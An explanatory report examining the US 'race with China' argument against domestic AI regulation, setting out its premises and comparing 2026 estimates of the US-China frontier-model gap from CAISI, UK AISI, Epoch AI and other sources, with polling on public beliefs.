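# Is Fear of Rival AI Capability Overestimated, and How Does It Affect Domestic AI Regulation?

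## The argument that rules at home help rivals abroad

In AI policy, the race argument is the claim that a government should drop, weaken or delay a rule on its own AI industry because a rival country would gain from that rule. In the United States, the rival is nearly always China. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made this argument in September 2026, after the largest American AI companies had endorsed slowing down their own work. He told CNN, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later, he told reporters that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

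Johnson objected to a halt in development, but in the same remarks to reporters he asked for independent auditors and for transparency from developers. He also did not object to companies slowing down voluntarily, which fits poorly with his concern about China. If an American pause would give China the lead, it would do so whether Congress ordered the pause or the companies agreed to it. One possible reply is that companies can resume as soon as they see China catching up, while Congress may need months to repeal a law. Phifer (2026), in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, reports that Johnson's other reason was that Congress knows less about the technology than the people building it. That may well be true, but it does not depend on competition with China.

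The competition is mostly over frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The capability gap is how far one country's best models trail another's, usually given in months; Brookings puts the Chinese lag at "several months or more". A trailing lab can shorten the gap by building on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) mention that the Chinese company DeepSeek did both when it built distilled variants of its R1 model on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. They also report an accusation by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs ran distillation campaigns of more than 16 million exchanges through roughly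 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

### The four premises

Set out in full, the race argument runs as follows.

Premise 1: The rival's AI is close behind the country's own, level with it, or ahead.

Premise 2: The proposed rule would slow domestic developers.

Premise 3: That delay would cost the country its lead.

Premise 4: Losing the lead would be worse than the harm the rule prevents.

Conclusion: The government should drop, weaken or delay the rule.

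In his sentence on CNN, Johnson states Premise 3 and assumes the others. The argument requires only that China be close enough for a delay to matter, not that it already be ahead. ChinaTechNews' *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026) reports that on the day of that interview President Trump also rejected a slowdown, even though he told reporters "We're leading China on AI".

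Fox News quoted Johnson telling a technology forum in March 2026 that America would win if industry helped and if "government resists the siren song of control". The policy analyst Adam Thierer told Congress that European regulation and state mandates would together squeeze American developers and undercut the effort to stay ahead of China. Arbel and Tokson cite Vice President Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.". They also cite Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's claim that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI systems whose aims do not quite match their users' aims. Phillips (2026), in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*, reports that Senator Ted Cruz said he would rather have American killer robots than Chinese ones. Cruz assumes that somebody will build the robots anyway. If so, a rule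 at home prevents very little harm, and Premise 4 becomes easy to accept.

### The rules at stake

How far a rule slows anybody depends on what it makes them do, and "regulation" covers very different things.

Transparency rules burden developers the least. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols for frontier models, and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed the claim that state rules like this could give China the lead. He is not a neutral source, since his company supported the bill's exemption, but publishing a document seems unlikely to delay a company large enough to be covered by many months.

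Pre-release review is government or outside testing of a model before the public can use it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) already test models. A mandatory test can delay a release for as long as the test takes, but the delay is shorter if testers start while the developer is still training the model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation with testing and auditing, risk assessments and evaluators embedded inside companies, and added speed limits on AI that improves itself and a general pacing of the frontier. Speed limits and pacing are intended to slow developers, so Premise 2 is not in dispute for those measures.

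Liability makes a company answer in court for harm it has already caused. It imposes no waiting period, although fear of lawsuits may make a company wait.

Supporters of the race argument usually want more federal preemption, which overrides or blocks state laws on the same matter. In June 2025 Johnson defended a provision that would have stopped states for ten years from "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating artificial intelligence models" (Caldwell, 2025, *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). He argued that heavy state rules could leave the country "in a compromised position against our enemies", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. People also called this provision a moratorium, so Johnson supported a moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025 and opposed one on AI development in 2026, citing China both times.

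AI export controls restrict foreign sales of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. They are meant to slow the rival, so fear of the rival tends to make them stricter. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to these chips and tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic, as an American AI company, has a commercial interest in saying so, but Chinese executives have said something similar against their own interest. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

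### What an overestimate changes

Overestimating a rival means believing its capability, progress or intent to be greater than the evidence at the time, or later records, support. This is directly relevant to Premise 1, which is a claim about where the rival stands. It is also relevant to Premise 3, because whether a delay loses the lead depends on how long the delay is relative to the gap and how fast the rival is moving.

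Suppose the leading country is eight months ahead and a testing rule delays each of its releases by one month without slowing research. Its lead falls to seven months. An official who believes the lead was only one month before the rule will think the rule eliminates it.

For a rule that slows research continuously, let *g* be the gap in months, *s* the fraction by which the rule slows the leader, and *r* the rival's speed, where 1 is the leader's speed before the rule. After *t* months the lead is

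*g* + (1 − *s* − *r*)*t*

and, if *r* + *s* is greater than 1, it runs out after *g* / (*r* + *s* − 1) months. Take a gap of eight months, a rule that slows the leader by 10 percent, and a rival exactly as fast as the leader used to be. The lead then lasts 80 months. If an official wrongly puts the gap at four months, it appears to last 40. If the official also believes the rival to be 10 percent faster than it is, only 20 months seem to remain. Two moderate errors have turned almost seven years into less than two.

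Underestimating the rival makes a rule seem to reduce the domestic lead by less than it would. A large enough overestimate can undermine the race argument altogether. A rival that was 10 percent faster would erase an eight-month lead in 80 months even without the rule, and if it were already far ahead, there would be no lead for the rule to reduce.

The formula treats the rival's speed as independent of the leader's, which Arbel and Tokson doubt. OpenAI kept the methods behind o1, its first reasoning model, secret when it released the model in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. If followers learn this much from the leader, a rule that slows the leader also slows them, and the leader loses less of its lead. The size of this effect is uncertain. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in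 the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades. They also think that o1 moved the contest towards algorithms, where Chinese labs could innovate on their own, and a rival that does so will not slow down just because the leader does.

### Failing with an accurate estimate

A correct estimate of the rival does not rescue the race argument, which can still fail at any of its premises.

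The argument fails at Premise 1 if an accurate estimate shows that the rival is far behind, or is close only in something irrelevant. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what a country is supposed to lead in, since benchmark scores, cyber defence, robotics, autonomous weapons and manufacturing can each have a different leader. He also asks whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, whether anyone can deploy it at scale, and whether it would survive the next model release. China might be two months behind on mathematics problems and years behind or ahead on military drones, and a single average figure would not show either gap.

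Premise 2 is weak for many of the lighter rules. In *AI Regulation and the China Question*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) points out that American AI companies can already be sued for libel, trespass and fraud, and can face criminal and antitrust cases. Nobody proposes suspending those laws until China passes the same ones. He would apply the same reasoning to a new AI regulator created to prevent harm inside the United States, as long as it did not stifle useful innovation.

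Premise 3 can fail even for a rule that slows developers on purpose. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a coordinated slowdown could give companies time for safety work without giving up the American lead. By Bauschard's account, Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Under that limit, each month by which Americans overestimate China's progress is a month of safety work they wrongly rule out. Premise 3 is also weaker if the rival faces burdens of its own. Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, notes that China already has an extensive system of AI rules, assessments, filing requirements and government oversight. This does not show that China's rules slow its labs as much as a given American rule would slow American ones, but it does mean that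 an American rule is not automatically one-sided.

The disagreement over Premise 4 is the deepest. Amodei holds that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" because the Chinese projects would run the risks of misaligned AI and, if they avoided those, could dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the claim that a better model would lead to military domination more asserted than demonstrated. Arbel and Tokson go further, arguing that AI competition has no finish line, that a lead brings modest and temporary benefits, and that racing for it raises the risk of war and catastrophic accidents. Sunstein makes the narrower argument that a rule against a domestic harm can be worth having whatever China does. Matt Reardon, a reader, objected in a comment on Sunstein's essay that the current dispute is mostly about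 rules strong enough to guard against existential risk, and that those rules affect exactly the capabilities in which a lead might be decisive. His objection seems right about moratoriums and speed limits but is much weaker against a duty to publish a safety protocol.

### Capability, speed and intent

People who call China a threat in AI may be making any of three judgments, about its present capability, how fast it will advance, or its intent, and each can be wrong without the others. Amodei made all three in a January 2026 passage quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He said China is "second only to the United States in AI capabilities" and is the country most likely to surpass the United States. He also noted that its government is autocratic and runs a high-tech surveillance state, from which readers will draw conclusions about its intent.

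Present capability is the easiest to check. Testers can give both countries' best models the same tasks in the same month, and they don't need permission if the models are open-weight. If China's best models clearly do worse, a claim that China has caught up is wrong. The main difficulty is that labs keep some models private, so an estimate may need correcting years later, when records come out.

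A claim about speed can be tested once it has a date and a number. Anthropic forecast that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped both the evasion of export controls and large-scale distillation. Anyone can compare that forecast with the actual gap in 2028, but the comparison will be fair only if the governments did what the forecast assumed. This is a general problem with forecasts made to influence policy. A warning that China will overtake the United States may fail to come true either because it was wrong or because Congress acted on it.

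A rival's intent covers what it is trying to build and what it would do with a lead. Budgets, official plans and deployments are evidence of intent, and archives sometimes provide better evidence decades later. According to Brookings, China's national programmes aim largely at putting AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government services, while its military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence. Anyone who claims that Beijing is staking everything on building the most powerful model first has to explain the programmes' emphasis on everyday use. That emphasis does not refute a claim about military aims, because the same model can run a factory or guide a drone. Intentions also change, and a government that gains an unexpected lead may find new uses for it.

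### Mistaken estimates and prudent ones

An official can plan for a stronger rival than the evidence suggests without overestimating that rival. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the official sees an 80 percent chance that China is nine months behind and a 20 percent chance that it is two months behind, and that a rule would delay domestic developers by three months. The rule would then carry a 20 percent chance of losing the lead. If losing the lead would be more than five times as bad as the harm the rule prevents, opposing the rule makes sense. The official could be wrong about those stakes and still have a sound estimate of China's position.

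Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger than the evidence warrants, whether by error or on purpose. A speech does this when it cites the two-month figure without its probability, as if China were simply two months behind. An estimate that later records contradict is a different case, since it may have been the best reading of the evidence at the time. A prudent official also has to be as cautious about AI accidents as about China. If officials assume the worst about China but only the likeliest outcome for accidents, that choice will often decide whether the rule survives.

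Outsiders cannot always tell whether officials are prudently allowing for a rival's strength or overestimating it by mistake. When The Daily Signal asked Johnson in June 2025 whether he would give up the ten-year block on state laws, he said that a lot of analysis lay behind it and that some of it "you have to receive in the SCIF", a secure room for classified information. Voters, and the state legislators whose laws he wanted to block, could not check what the analysts had concluded about China or how sure they were.

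## How the gap between American and Chinese AI is measured

Much of the evidence about China's position is public, so voters and legislators can check it. Several organisations have published estimates of the capability gap, which range from about one month to about eight for Chinese models from 2026. The estimates differ mostly because analysts choose different tests and convert scores into time in different ways.

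### From scores to months

Nearly everyone measures the gap the same way. Testers give models from both countries the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and combine each model's results into one score. They then take the score of China's best model and count the months between when an American model first reached it and when the Chinese model did.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, scores models with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the independent analyst scaling01 (2026), explains that Epoch AI assumes each model has a single underlying ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty (the ability at which a model would score 50 percent) and a slope (how sharply scores rise with ability). Epoch AI then finds the values that best fit all its results. A model can therefore get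 a score without taking every test, and Epoch AI has less need to decide by hand how much each benchmark counts.

To measure the gap on each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score so far and counts the time since the leading American model last scored no higher. Scores within one point of each other count as equal. The widest gap was 14 months, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024. The narrowest gap was four months and the average was seven.

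A more recent case shows how much the measured lag can change when the index is refitted. In mid-December 2025 the best Chinese score was 145.3, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had 146.8, more than a point higher, so the lag was eight months. Epoch AI then refitted the index. In the scores it published in 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, rose from 144.6 to 146.5, while o3 rose by only half a point, to 147.3. DeepSeek's model is now within a point of both o3 and Grok 4, which was released in July 2025. The same rule now gives a lag of a little over four months for the same day in December, although neither country's models had changed.

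Labs release a new best model only every few months, so the frontier rises in steps. If a small revision lifts the trailing model past a step, the measured gap shrinks by several months at once. An analyst can instead fit a smooth trend line to each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines, but this can hide a sudden change in pace.

The measured gap also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It counted an open model as caught up unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model's estimated score must be strictly higher, the average rises to six months. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this gap approximates the one between the two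 countries.

### CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI adapted its method from exam marking, where examiners use one set of answers to work out both how able each student is and how hard each question is. It gives every model an ability *θ* and every task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

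*p* = σ(*θ* − *δ*)

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance.

A model's odds of success on a task, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal e^(*θ* − *δ*), where *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, *δ* cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI converts abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success.

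OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 on that scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are roughly 14 times DeepSeek's (10^(460/400)). CAISI gives each score a margin of error of 28 points, so if the two errors are independent, the true ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

Fourteen times the odds can look like a huge gap or hardly any. On a task that DeepSeek's model has a 10 percent chance of solving, GPT-5.5 has about a 61 percent chance. Where DeepSeek's chance is 50 percent, GPT-5.5's is 93 percent, and where it is 97 percent, GPT-5.5's is 99.8 percent. An easy benchmark will therefore show two models almost level even if one is much more capable. CAISI's results for the two models have this pattern:

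| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 79% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 97% |
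| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% |

CAISI gives the five domains equal weight, and gives each benchmark equal weight within its domain. The three mathematics tests, on which the models are nearly level, therefore count for as much together as the one test of abstract reasoning. GPT-5.5 leads by 14 points in a plain average of the nine results, and by 20 points when the results are averaged within domains first. CAISI fits a formula to the results instead of averaging them, but its weights also widen the gap. The weighting is reasonable, because without it a tester could shrink the gap just by adding more school mathematics. Still, the gap is much smaller for someone who cares mainly about mathematics and science.

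Two of the nine tests are held-out, which means the testers keep the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. The ARC Prize Foundation holds the ARC-AGI-2 set, although a few outside parties may have seen it. CAISI built the other, PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in a different programming language.

On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro is roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which implies a lag of about two months. On CAISI's tests it is level with GPT-5, which implies a lag of about eight months. Both sets of scores can be accurate. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the difference. DeepSeek selected the benchmarks for its own report, while CAISI committed to its list in advance, and V4 Pro did worse on several tests that DeepSeek had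 left out.

Estimates also differed for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it at most two months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched its overall capability to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which is older than both models in Z.ai's comparison.

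### Gaps in percent

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret than a lag in months. Stanford's 2026 AI Index recorded a 39-point gap between the best American and Chinese models on Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The same gap was also reported as 2.7 percent.

Arena's ratings work like Elo ratings in chess, where only the difference between two ratings matters. With a 39-point lead, voters should prefer the leading model about 56 percent of the time (1/(1 + 10^(−39/400))). Expressing that lead as a percentage of a rating is meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the lead from 2.7 percent to about 1.6 percent without changing any predicted vote.

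A 56 percent win rate does not show that two models are nearly equal in ability either. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), voters also preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini, OpenAI's smaller and cheaper version, around 56 percent of the time, even though GPT-5 mini does quite a bit worse on some benchmarks. Both models can probably give good answers to many of the questions people ask on such a site.

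Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, also estimates the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the estimated Chinese shortfall in performance averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, then fell to 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, cites a Bloomberg figure of around 3 percent by October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash.

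If these percentages all come from comparable tests, Chinese models have been catching up quickly on those tests. How many months behind they are is much less clear. A 3 percent gap could equal a few weeks of American progress or half a year, depending on how fast scores were rising. Also, when models are near the maximum score on a test, their scores cannot be far apart.

### Kimi K3

The choice of test mattered even more for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. It ranked first on WebDev Arena, where models build web pages, and third on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Scaling01 converted the Artificial Analysis result into a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months.

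On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. Using Epoch AI's early results and some of Moonshot's, scaling01 calculated an ECI score of about 155.5 for K3, which implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. That range is too narrow, because the score has a 90 percent interval from 153.9 to 158.2. In Epoch AI's list from May 2026, the bottom of the interval matches GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and the top matches GPT-5.5, from April 2026. The lag could therefore be anywhere from about three to seven months.

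scaling01 treats the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability because agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of it. Moonshot's selection of 35 benchmarks was also lopsided. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable 5 on 12, but 24 tested vision or agents, and none tested cyber, biology or chemistry.

K3 did worst on cyber tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 tasks based on real software flaws and recorded how far each model got. K3 never reached the most severe outcome, which would let an attacker take over the target. The most cyber-capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

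Zero out of 41 is strong evidence of a gap, but it does not prove that K3 can never succeed. By a standard rule of thumb, a model with a true success rate as high as 7 percent could still plausibly fail all 41 times. Counting only the hardest outcome also ignores partial progress. With partial credit, K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in cyber. On a separate test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven.

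*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an earlier UK AISI analysis that did not include K3, put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capability. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. But UK AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, which were among the largest in its records.

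These lags all measure backward, from the level Chinese models have reached now to when American models reached it. If an American lab made a large jump three months ago and no Chinese lab has matched it, the lag can be as short as three months, whether China needs one more month to match it or twelve. A forward-looking gap is an estimate of how long China will take to reach today's American level. Scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a plausible range of roughly 9 to 14 months. The projection depends on Chinese progress staying on trend, and on a score for Mythos Preview that scaling01 had to convert from Anthropic's own version of the index.

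The relevant gap for a full American pause is the forward-looking one, meaning how long China would take to reach the current American level. A lab that stopped today would keep its lead until then. Most published estimates instead measure how long ago American models reached China's current level. If China advances more slowly than the United States, these estimates understate how long a pause could last. A pause would also leave Chinese labs with no newer American models to learn from, which could slow them.

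The main estimates for 2026 are these:

| Source | Chinese model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's five domains | about 8 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own selection | about 2 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | CAISI's overall score | about 6 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
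| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

Broad and held-out tests put Chinese AI roughly four to eight months behind American AI. Shorter estimates come from tests that a developer selected or that focus heavily on everyday work. On this evidence, China was still months behind in general ability in the summer of 2026.

### How far to trust the tests

One objection is that outsiders cannot inspect private benchmarks. This matters for DeepSeek V4 Pro because most of its deficit came from three tests, and two of them were the private ones. If PortBench favoured American models for some irrelevant reason, few people could notice. But if CAISI published the tasks, developers could train on them, and the test would soon measure memorisation. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, plausibly because their developers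 tune them harder for the public ones. K3's poor result in cyber came from a public benchmark, which Carnegie Mellon University developed.

Testers may also underestimate Chinese models because of poor elicitation, meaning that they don't find the prompts, tools and settings with which the models perform best. American companies, by contrast, know their own models well. UK AISI says its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly. When CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on mathematics without the prompt that Z.ai recommends, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower.

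But CAISI did use that prompt, along with the developers' recommended settings. UK AISI's matches between open and closed models stayed the same when it allowed 20 times as much text per task. American models may also have untapped ability, since few testers spend the time and money needed to find any model's limit. Better elicitation could probably shorten the estimated lag by some weeks, but it seems unlikely to remove four to eight months.

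Readers also have reason to be suspicious of CAISI's evaluations because the agency belongs to a government with a stake in the result. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The CAISI press release credited President Trump's AI plan and described part of the agency's job as advancing American leadership in AI.

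CAISI has nevertheless published results that do not suit that message. In December 2025 it reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test by 93.1 to 91.8. In May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on most tests. Agreement from evaluators outside CAISI is better evidence that its results are reliable. UK AISI and CAISI both rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on cyber capability, although UK AISI rated it level with the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. Britain is an ally that runs some tests jointly with CAISI, so UK AISI is not a fully independent check. Epoch AI, which is outside government, estimates average lags of four to seven months, fairly close to the official estimates.

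Unreleased models make the gap harder to measure. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If a Chinese lab releases its best model within days of finishing it, comparing release dates understates the American lead by several weeks. Scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the United States could account for about a month of this difference.

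China may have unreleased models too. Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases, and a state laboratory would have little reason to publish anything. A secret Chinese model far ahead of the public ones is possible, but training it would take computing power, which Chinese developers are short of.

### Compute and cost

"Compute" is the processing power used to train, test and run AI models. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. It also estimates that training GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, a figure it labels speculative, or about sixteen times the 4.2 × 10^24 it estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2.

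More compute does not reliably produce a better model. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations to train, more than 100 times as many as DeepSeek-V3.2, but its ECI score is only one point higher. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out five months later, after training methods had improved. Someone judging by compute alone would have placed China much further behind than test scores indicate.

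Chinese labs can make up for scarce compute by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and distillation. Epoch AI doubts that the first two help Chinese labs much more than richer labs, which also employ excellent researchers and can read whatever Chinese labs publish. Distillation helps followers more than leaders. Epoch AI's weak guess is that it can reduce the compute a lab needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from exchanges with Claude, while researchers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion.

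Distillation has limits as well. R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA-Diamond, but the smallest model that DeepSeek distilled from it scored 33.8 percent. Distilled models may also do well on familiar benchmarks and worse elsewhere. A White House adviser accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain K3's weakness in cyber. The results fit that explanation, but they would look much the same if Moonshot had put little effort into cyber.

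Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because export controls limit China's supply of chips while American companies build enormous data centres. It quoted Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, who said the gap might actually be widening. Bloomberg's percentages have fallen since then, which suggests that the gap has narrowed. In late November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

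Ahmed's warning and Bloomberg's 3 percent figure from October can both be right, because Bloomberg compared test scores at one moment and Ahmed was writing about where the gap might go. The trend lines differ by test. On ECI, scaling01 found no date when Chinese models would catch up, but on the Artificial Analysis index they would pass American models in late 2027. In the formula for how long a lead lasts, the rival's speed *r* is even less certain than the gap *g*, because analysts using different tests disagree on whether China is moving faster or slower than the United States.

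Chinese models compare better on cost. On five of seven benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that CAISI considered comparable in both ability and price. DeepSeek's model ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. In UK AISI's cyber tests, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 on tasks that both always solved. Low prices help explain why people use Chinese models so heavily. China Daily reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model over 30 days in September and October 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Many people use American models through the companies' own services, so OpenRouter overstates China's share of use.

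A cheap model can sometimes make up for lower ability through repeated tries. If it solves a task once in ten independent tries on average, it has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in seven. This works only where someone can tell a success from a failure and can tolerate the failures, and it does not help on tasks that the model never solves.

### What the benchmarks leave out about military use

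Arguments about an AI race are often about military power, which none of these tests measure. The simulated company network probably comes closest, and UK AISI and CAISI are careful about what they conclude from it. Nobody defends the network, the attacker isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure there was a route to the end. K3 completed one run in ten, from which the testers conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once somebody has given it access. Disabling an actively defended military network would be much harder.

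Most military uses resemble the tests even less. A drone needs software that runs on a small chip with a poor connection, and an intelligence service needs a model that works with its own secret data. In both cases, fitting AI well into equipment and training may matter more than having a model that is a few months ahead.

As scaling01 points out, in an all-out conflict the number and speed of a country's chips would determine how many copies of a model it could run. By that standard, the United States may have a larger advantage than the lag in months suggests. A benchmark score describes one copy of a model working on one task. It doesn't measure how many copies either army could run, or what they could do against an opponent who fights back.

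## What the public, officials and analysts believe about China's AI

GLM-5.2, the leading Chinese model of June 2026, was about six months behind the American frontier on CAISI's tests. In the same month, three times as many Americans thought China was ahead in AI as thought the United States was. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) gives the answers of 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June, in percent:

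| Group | US more advanced | About equal | China more advanced | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 12 | 18 | 36 | 33 |
| Men | 18 | 22 | 31 | 29 |
| Women | 7 | 14 | 41 | 37 |
| Republicans and leaners | 17 | 20 | 30 | 33 |
| Democrats and leaners | 9 | 16 | 43 | 32 |
| Use AI chatbots | 16 | 20 | 36 | 28 |
| Do not use them | 9 | 16 | 36 | 38 |

Pew asked about "developing artificial intelligence" and left people to decide what that covered. If they took it to mean frontier models, only the 12 percent who chose the United States were right, and 54 percent wrongly put China level or ahead. But someone thinking of factories or scientific papers could reasonably have answered "China". Fortune (2026), drawing on Stanford's AI Index, reports that China leads the United States nearly nine to one in industrial robots. China also had 20.6 percent of AI research citations in 2024, compared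 with 12.6 percent for the United States. The poll shows that Americans think highly of Chinese AI, but it is weaker evidence that they misjudge frontier models.

Chatbot users were less likely than other people to be unsure which country was ahead in AI, and more likely to say the United States was. But 36 percent of each group said China was ahead. Among those with an opinion, that is half of users and 59 percent of non-users, so chatbot users' answers were only slightly more accurate.

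More Democrats than Republicans thought China was ahead in AI, but only 34 percent of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. Overestimating China apparently does not make people want to race. However, these figures are averages for whole parties, and the Democrats who thought China was ahead may be the ones who care most about leading.

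Johnson's version of the race argument, that America would "lose our edge", assumes that America is ahead, but more than a third of Americans think China is. They may still want lighter rules so that American companies can catch up, but that is a different argument from protecting a lead.

### Officials, executives and commentators

When people who influence policy gave a number, it was much closer to the measurements. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reports that on 8 June 2026 David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, put the American lead at six to nine months. That fits CAISI's estimates of six to eight months for the Chinese models of that spring and summer.

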